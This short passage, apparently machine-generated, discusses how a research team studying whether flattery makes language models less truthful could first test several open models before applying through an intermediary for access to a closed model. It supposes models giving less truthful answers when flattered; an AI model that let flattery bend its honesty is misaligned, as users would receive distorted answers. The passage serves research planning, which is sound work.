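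The flattery team could therefore extend its first trial to several open models. If flattery made all of them less truthful by a similar amount, a closed model would probably behave much the same, and the team might not need to apply. If the effect varied widely, or grew with the size of the model, the team couldn't use the open models to predict how a larger closed one would behave. An intermediary that asked every applicant for this comparison would receive fewer requests and have a better reason to take each one to the company.
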